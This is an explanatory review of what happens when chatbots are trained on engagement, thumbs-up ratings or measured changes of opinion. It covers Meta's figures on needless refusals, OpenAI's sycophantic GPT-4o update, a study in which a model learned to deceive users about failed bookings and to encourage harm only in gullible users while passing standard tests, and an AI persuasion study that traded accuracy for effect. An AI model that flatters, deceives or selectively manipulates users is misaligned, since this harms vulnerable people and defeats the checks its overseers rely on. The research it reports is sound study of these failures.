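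Needless refusals in chats from the public also fell, from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. A chatbot that turns down fewer harmless requests will probably hold more conversations, so part of the rise in engagement may reflect a better product. Replies shrank from 68 tokens in version 8 to 45 in version 15, although training on preferences usually makes text longer.

The models' general ability declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, against 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. On MBPP, a test of simple programming, it scored 66.6% against 86.0%. The MATH score then rose to 58.7% by version 14 while engagement was still rising, so engagement and mathematical ability were not directly opposed. The MBPP score fell further, to 55.8%. Few people ask an invented character to write code, but the same training would do more harm to a general assistant.

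Nie and colleagues mention wellbeing as one purpose of the chats but report no measure of it. They also don't report whether users became dependent on the characters, slept less, saw friends less often, or wished they had spent less time chatting. A lonely person who can't stop talking to a character raises breadth and depth just as someone who enjoys the chats does.

### Companion chatbots and wellbeing

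Research on companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, has had mixed results. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites one study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact, and another in which some users of the companion app Replika credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. It also cites several studies that link using these chatbots with greater loneliness, and with growing emotional dependence in some users.

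The longest study of the question covers Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters much like Meta's. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the start still did so at the end, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing. Time with other people accounted for most of this link. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing.

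The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with a drop of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with people, and an increase of one standard deviation in time with people was associated with a rise of about 0.14 in wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a decrease in wellbeing of 0.02 standard deviations associated with heavier use through less time with people. The study was observational and measured chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the influence could run the other way. For example, someone might start chatting more because their friends had moved away. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found a stronger negative link between chatbot companionship and wellbeing among intensive users, but acknowledges that unhappy people may be more likely to seek out chatbots and use them heavily.

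An experiment can establish the direction of cause, at least over a short period. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes on most days with people who played word games. After three weeks, the groups differed significantly in how much they wanted to connect with others, but not in loneliness, social health or relationships. This is reassuring about moderate use but less informative about people who chat for hours a day or continue for a year.

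Judging Meta's method requires comparing a chatbot trained for engagement with an otherwise similar one that was not, and none of these studies does this. Meta's A/B tests already assign users to versions at random, so the company could add a few survey questions to them. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 39,000 answers per group, which is feasible for a service with millions of users. A week is too short for most effects on wellbeing to appear, so Meta would need to keep users in their assigned groups for longer.

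### What the laws restrict

The first American laws on companion chatbots cover what the chatbot tells users and how the company handles a crisis, but they do not restrict training for engagement. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Companies must also remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break, and give them some protection from sexual content.

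According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft went further by requiring reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Built In, a technology news site, reports that legislators removed the ban on rewards after negotiations, and that some child-safety advocates then withdrew their support. Even the earlier draft covered the chatbot's behavior, so whether it applied to a model trained on continuation would have depended on how courts read "encouraging".

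New York's first law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, has a similar scope. It requires disclosure and a crisis procedure, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), comes closest to regulating engagement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans "unsafe" features for users under 18, including flattery, emotional appeals, claims to have human feelings, and the use of personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. The law applies to general assistants as well as companions, and companies must provide the restricted version to everyone whose age they have not checked.

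One item on the list bans outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. The awkward wording appears to allow optimising for engagement as long as the guardrails hold. The law covers only outputs, so a company may still train a chatbot on engagement but must then make sure the chatbot doesn't flatter children. As a penalty, though, a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), policy analyst Justine Gluck questions where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

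Other states have taken up the idea that California dropped. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that existed before New York's second one. All 12 require disclosure and a crisis procedure. Ten also impose duties towards minors, generally including reasonable measures against manipulating users or maximising their engagement, for example with points or rewards. Nine of the laws take effect only in 2027, so it is not yet clear whether regulators will treat a reward model that favours longer chats as a way of maximising engagement.

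California has passed a stricter law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors can chat, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. ABC News adds that developers must assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could ask how a company trained its model, which no one can learn from reading individual replies. Version 11 of Meta's model raised depth by 18%, but that is an average over a very large number of chats and would rarely be visible in a single reply.

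## Thumbs-up ratings and flattery in ChatGPT

Meta decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a target for reinforcement learning, partly because a model that predicted them gave high scores to flattery. OpenAI included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the reward it used to update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

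OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the tests in more detail.

### What went into the update

OpenAI trains each new version of ChatGPT's model with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The reward combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model.

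The April update changed ChatGPT's use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

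Suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal but loses by 1.5 points on users' ratings. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points. At 40% the two answers tie. At 50% the flattering one leads by 0.25, so training favours it even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer 1 point higher.

Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw this as a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

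### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its usual test questions, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. It then ran A/B tests with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Four of them said the company had tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on users, who preferred the answers from one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

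The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it also counted thumbs-up ratings. If flattery gets thumbs-ups in training, it will probably get them in the test too.

Employees who talked to the model were less happy. OpenAI calls this part of its review a "vibe check", and some of the expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had seemed too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review.

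OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

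### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests showed, but it is much less certain why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" is that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer, reporting that OpenAI's teams found that the cause was the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

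Retraining the same model without the thumbs-up reward would give strong evidence about whether that reward caused the flattery, but neither OpenAI nor the newspaper reports such a run.

The reward OpenAI added in April cannot explain why the March version of ChatGPT was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the late-March version, which OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. User ratings may still have contributed in March, since OpenAI describes them in its first account as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

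Several harmless-looking changes could plausibly have added up to a harmful one. In the formula for the best achievable model, rewards are added inside an exponential, so their effects on the odds of a text multiply. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of its replies, which is odds of 2 to 98, and each of three changes triples those odds. Any one change raises the share to about 6%, which testers could easily miss. All three together raise the odds to 54 to 98, or about 36% of replies.

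### Whether people rate flattery higher

OpenAI's A/B test involved real users, but it compared whole models. HH differed from the other versions in more than its flattery, so people may have preferred it for other reasons. OpenAI did not say in either account how large the preference was.

ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update as soon as it was released, which seems to contradict the test. People who complain in public are not a random sample of users, which may explain the difference. Flattery may also please people at first but annoy them with repetition, in which case ratings of single replies would miss the problem. This second explanation fits OpenAI's first account, in which the company admitted that it had neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

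Some users do want the validation. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about flattery in particular. A better test would show randomly chosen users the same advice with and without flattery, and ask them to rate it immediately and a few weeks later.

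The harm to some users is better documented than its cause. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH cannot account for all of these cases, because it was the default for only a few days and the conversations continued through the spring and summer.

### Release rules and stated aims

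After the rollback, OpenAI made behaviour problems, including those with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had already promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

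In May 2025, OpenAI was studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT only as research, separately from its pre-release checks. By October it had added tests for emotional reliance, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists among its new benchmarks.

OpenAI has been less clear about which metrics it wants to raise. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It adds that OpenAI had changed how it uses feedback, but does not describe the change. However, it treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on daily returns.

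Return visits don't show whether a chatbot is doing its users good. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use it more. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

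OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model should also consider what a user might think after learning more or reflecting, while leaving the decision to the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency among the five values, meaning that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

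A thumbs-up measures immediate approval, so a model trained only on thumbs-ups would follow this rule poorly. But the rule covers how the model behaves rather than how it is trained, so OpenAI could still include ratings in the reward if other signals outweighed them. The 2025 Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI still released the April update.

### Training on simulated ratings

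Months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model learns when user ratings are its main reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on conversations with simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of task.

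| Task | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Has a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence | Support for carrying on | Encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
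| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion in the question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

For most tasks, another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Llama gave it. For advice on an action, they used GPT-4o-mini instead, because Llama did not play the user realistically enough.

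Real users rate one reply at a time, so their thumbs-ups do not come as preference pairs. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that trains a model on single replies labelled good or bad. In each round, they generated a batch of conversations with the current model, treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and trained the model on both groups. They then used the new version to generate the next batch, and continued until the ratings levelled off.

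Before training, Llama behaved well in almost all conversations, though it behaved badly in some about harmful actions and had a fairly strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking about taking medication from work and selling it to buy scratch cards. The trained model calls the plan clever and describes how to keep anyone from noticing.

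Problematic behaviour also rose sharply when the researchers repeated the experiment with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, including larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. They had also tried a method much like rejection sampling, which gave similar results, though the models learned more slowly and less reliably. The behaviour therefore seems to come more from the ratings than from KTO.

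### When only a few users are vulnerable

Many people who ask for help with a gambling problem would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with a mixed population in which only the vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with notes from the chatbot's memory about the user's job, history and character. The notes suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

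Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate answers. As a hypothetical example, suppose vulnerable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a responsible one 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. The model would then get the highest ratings by giving harmful replies only to vulnerable users.

| How the model behaves | Average rating |
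| --- | --- |
| Responsibly with everyone | 7.92 |
| Harmfully with everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmfully with vulnerable users only | 8.02 |

Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average rating, but only by 0.10 points, which a company might well mistake for a small improvement in quality. Training can still teach the model to do this because it uses the conversations with the most extreme ratings. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round and kept the 10 best as positive examples. About 3 of the 160 would involve a vulnerable user, and if harmful replies to those users earned the top ratings, those conversations would make up nearly a third of the positive examples.

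The model could learn which users to exploit even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In follow-up runs with half the users vulnerable, the researchers either removed the notes or made favourite colour, red or blue, the only difference in them. In the colour runs, only users who liked red rewarded harmful replies. The model learned this faster than it had learned to exploit gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful.

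In another run, vulnerable users and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Such mistakes would probably become rarer if fewer users were vulnerable. With the ratings above, a harmful reply gains 5 points from a vulnerable user and loses 6 from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is vulnerable is above 6/11, or 55%. When half of all users are vulnerable, a slight hint that a user is one of them is enough. When 2% are, the hint has to be about 59 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. The result at 2% therefore depended on clear notes about each user's character. The runs with other cues used an even mix of vulnerable and other users.

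A real chatbot may have cues of that quality, since ChatGPT's memory can hold months of personal details. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### How much the simulation assumes

The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, made the booking tool fail every time, and had users who tried something harmful enjoy it. It is fair to object that this setup made the result almost inevitable for any algorithm that learns to raise ratings. Williams and colleagues had expected more difficulty, because the best-rated replies went against Llama's safety training and KTO explores only by random sampling.

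The researchers concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, but say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge from ordinary training in plausible situations. They don't estimate how often it does. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users rate replies this way. Some users like hearing that they are right, some rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and none can see a booking tool fail. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

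The size of this minority is unclear. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. The 2% in the experiment lies between these estimates, but none of the figures measures how many people would reward a harmful reply.

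Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real users because it would be expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to manipulate than evaluators, because a model usually has no information about the individual evaluator and must find tricks that work on evaluators in general.

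They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One was Chai, which rewarded longer conversations, as discussed in the previous section. This pattern suggests that training on user feedback may have contributed to the harm, but companion apps also attract lonelier users and may have had weaker safety training than a general assistant.

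Their reply makes a convincing case that such training can produce manipulation, but gives little evidence of how much to expect in a real product. The simulated users rated every response, and the main runs included no other reward to counteract those ratings. In ChatGPT, the ratings were one signal among several, which may be why HH became embarrassing within days instead of being dangerous to a few people in ways that would be much harder to discover.

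### Remedies that helped and backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to preserve the model's good behaviour by mixing two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the examples.

Filtering worked better and often reduced harmful behaviour. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. No version was consistently best, and the benefits of the most promising ones did not add up when they were combined.

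In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveller who was told a false booking had gone through will eventually discover the lie, but one who was talked out of the trip may never realise that the doubts about the weather were a way to hide a software error.

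For bookings and harmful actions, the filter often missed manipulation because the manipulation was subtle. For therapy and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. Such a filter blocks individual examples but doesn't change which behaviour the ratings reward, so the model can move towards whatever the filter lets through.

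Asking the model to reason before it answered did not help either. The researchers gave a trained model a hidden scratchpad, which they had not used in training, but reasoning there almost never led it to avoid a harmful answer. It usually justified the answer as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

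### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

The researchers also ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained only with users who rewarded harm. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model.

This makes sense if the model has learned to behave badly only in certain situations. A general test contains no notes about a gullible user who wants permission to gamble, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers with a secret phrase. In this case, the trigger is a type of user, and nobody put it there deliberately.

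Mixing in safety data made the tests even less informative. It improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

These results matter for OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each release. Such a test would probably have caught HH, which flattered people openly and everywhere, but a model whose worst behaviour appeared with only a few users could still pass. Language-model judges did recognise the overt cases in therapy and politics when given conversations of the kind used in training. For a commercial chatbot, those conversations are private, and only the company can search them.

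## Changes in political opinion measured by survey

A survey can measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind by asking the same questions before and after it. This is a more direct measure than a thumbs-up, which shows only that the person liked a reply. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used survey answers of this kind to train a reward model for political persuasion. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

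### Asking the same questions twice

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults recruited and paid through the research website Prolific. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357.

Each participant received one of 707 political positions at random. One was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants marked on scales from 0 to 100 how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. Their opinion score was the average of the three answers, with the one about a bad idea reversed. They then explained their view in writing, talked with a language model and answered the three questions again.

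The researchers told the model to argue for the position without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Participants had to stay for two turns to earn their fee and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes.

A control group talked with GPT-4o about something non-political, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between this group's average opinion afterwards and that of the people who had a political conversation. For example, if opinions average 60 after a political conversation and 51 after one about cats, and both groups started with the same average, the effect is 9 points. The control group accounts for changes that happen anyway when people answer a question twice, but not for people reporting agreement out of politeness, because only those who heard an argument knew which answer the chatbot was arguing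 for.

### A reward model for changes of opinion

The first experiment used ordinary models and supplied the training data for the other two. Hackenburg and colleagues cut off 56,283 of its conversations after every turn, so a seven-turn conversation became seven examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the full conversation would be. To keep the model from overfitting, they also had it predict the person's next message, whether the person had given the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation.

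Unlike Meta's advertising data, these conversations contain no preference pairs. Each participant saw only one reply at each turn, so there is no record of how the same person would have reacted to a different one. Every turn in a conversation also shares the same final result, although some turns must have helped more than others. A reward model trained this way can base its predictions on the person's starting opinion instead of the reply. Meta's advertising team avoided this kind of shortcut by training on pairs, so a better persuasion reward model is probably possible.

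In the later experiments, the researchers used best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model chose among 12 candidate replies to each message (20 in the third experiment). Where the results below describe a small model becoming more persuasive, the improvement comes from this selection and the small model is unchanged.

Picking the best of 12 replies is also a fairly weak form of optimisation. It gives a KL divergence of at most 1.6 nats per reply, while OpenAI's 2019 experiment allowed 10 nats for a single cheerful sentence. The 12 candidates also all followed whichever persuasion strategy the prompt had assigned, so the reward model could not select a reply that cited statistics over one that told a story. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think that their results are a lower bound. They did not try reinforcement learning, which could optimise much more strongly and might have moved opinions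 further or led to overoptimisation.

The researchers also conclude that people with little computing power could use these techniques to build highly persuasive systems from small open models. This conclusion is weakened by their own system's reliance on OpenAI. Its reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI can refuse to serve a customer it catches running a propaganda campaign. A propagandist who lost access would need an open reward model. Training one seems feasible, but these experiments don't show how well it would work.

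### How far opinions moved

The second experiment compared the reward model with supervised fine-tuning, in which two open Llama models learned to imitate 9,270 persuasive conversations. The commercial models could only be used with the reward model. The table shows each version's effect in points, compared with the control group.

| Language model | Experiment | Ordinary version | After imitation | With reward model |
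| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Second | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Second | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.38 | – | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Second | 8.55 | – | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 | – | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Third | 8.62 | – | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | – | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 | – | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Third | 11.76 | – | 12.74 |

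The reward model added 2.32 points across the two open models. For the commercial models, it added nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third, a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, so the candidates the reward model selects from differ less. The larger number of candidates in the third experiment probably made little difference, because if scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is only about 15% further above the average than the best of 12.

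The paper's abstract reports that training methods increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This matches the result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the weakest model in the comparison, whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points (8.97 / 5.93 = 1.51). Judging by the reported errors, that gain of 3 points is uncertain by about a point either way. The same calculation gives a gain of 28% for the larger Llama and about 6% for the commercial models, which gained 0.63 points on an average of 9.8. After training, the small Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but well behind GPT-4.5.

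Imitation added 0.26 points on average, which could be chance. The problem is probably that the examples were chosen using a noisy measure. The researchers picked the quarter of conversations after which people had moved furthest beyond what their background and earlier answers predicted. Suppose the persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 2 points, while individual reactions have one of 15 points, roughly what the reported errors imply. People in the top quarter would then have moved about 19 points more than predicted, but their conversations would be only 0.3 points more persuasive than average. The rest would be due to luck, or to people who were unusually easy to persuade. A model trained on such conversations therefore mostly imitates ordinary ones. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes, so more of the luck could average out.

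Giving the system information about the participant helped only a little, adding 0.43 points on average and less than one point with every method. In some conversations the system was given the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in the later experiments also their age, education, party and other details. Much of the public worry about AI and politics is about messages tailored to individual voters, and these results support it only weakly.

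The largest difference from training was between two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size. OpenAI's March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computation in pretraining adds 1.59 points. The March version is probably the one that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its flattering April update. Unless OpenAI was deliberately training for persuasion, its ordinary training had a larger effect than a reward model built to increase persuasion.

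### More claims in each conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the persuasive models succeeded by including more information. Using GPT-4o, they counted 466,769 checkable claims. They also compared eight persuasion instructions. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the other person's views, did worse than that basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion.

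The number of claims explains the effect of the instructions better than the effect of the reward model. The reward model added only 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, or about 15%. Most of the gain must have come from other features of the chosen replies. For example, they may have contained more relevant facts or dealt better with the person's objections. Participants reported learning more when the reward model was used, by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale.

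The estimate of 0.30 points per claim is also uncertain. It comes from comparing instructions that differed in much more than the number of claims they produced, and the underlying correlation of 0.77 has an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Additional claims may also have diminishing returns. In the third experiment, the instruction to use facts produced about 17 more claims than the simple instruction did, but only 2.8 points more persuasion, or 0.16 points per additional claim.

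If the amount of information does matter, a language model has an advantage over a person, who has to remember the facts and type them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts, and the researchers again hypothesize that this is because it can supply information faster.

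### The loss of accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked each claim and scored it from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but most of the things that made models more persuasive lowered that share.

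| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model, commercial models in the third experiment | +0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model lowers accuracy by 2.22 percentage points and also increases the number of claims, and both changes add inaccurate claims. A conversation with 5 claims, 75% of them accurate (close to the average for these models), would contain 1.25 inaccurate claims. With the reward model, it would contain 6.15 claims, about 73% of them accurate, which raises the number of inaccurate claims by a third, to 1.67.

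Prompting reduced accuracy more than the reward model did. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction reduced the share from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Anyone can write such a prompt, and the one in the study asked only for evidence and expert opinion, not for made-up claims.

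To estimate how far all the methods together could shift opinion, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of methods. These conversations shifted opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

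False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it became slightly less persuasive, though the difference could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of the experiments, after controlling for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models run out of reliable facts as they add more claims, and then use weaker material.

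The reward model predicts changes of opinion, not accuracy, so a false claim scores as well as a true one if it is equally persuasive. A developer could add a penalty for claims that fail the automatic check, though nobody in this study tried it. If the false claims were not helping to persuade people, the penalty should reduce the system's performance less than a similar one reduced that of Microsoft's advertising model.

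### How long the effect lasted

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first experiment again after a month. GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.80 to 3.17 points (36% of the original effect) in one set of conversations and from 8.99 to 3.75 points (42%) in the other. They call the changes in opinion durable, which is fair, since many persuasion experiments never check whether effects last.

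The same follow-up included participants who had read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message's effect was 6.05 points at first and 3.00 after a month. The conversation's lead over the message was almost 3 points at first and had nearly vanished after a month, though the margins of error are wide enough that some of it may have remained. The paper reports no such follow-up for the reward model, so the extra 2.32 points from that model may have faded in the same way.

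The experiments did not measure votes, so it is also hard to say what these points would mean in an election. If opinions were spread evenly over the scale and everybody moved by 2.32 points, about 2.3% of people would cross from opposing a policy to supporting it, or 0.9% if 40% of the shift lasted. A choice between parties is probably harder to change than an opinion about a policy that somebody has hardly considered.

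### Outside a paid survey

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to spend time on a study and had to have at least a short conversation to be paid. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit on their results, since few people may choose to have the long, dense discussions that worked best. Their sample was also not representative of the UK, but adjusting for age, sex and education barely changed the results they checked.

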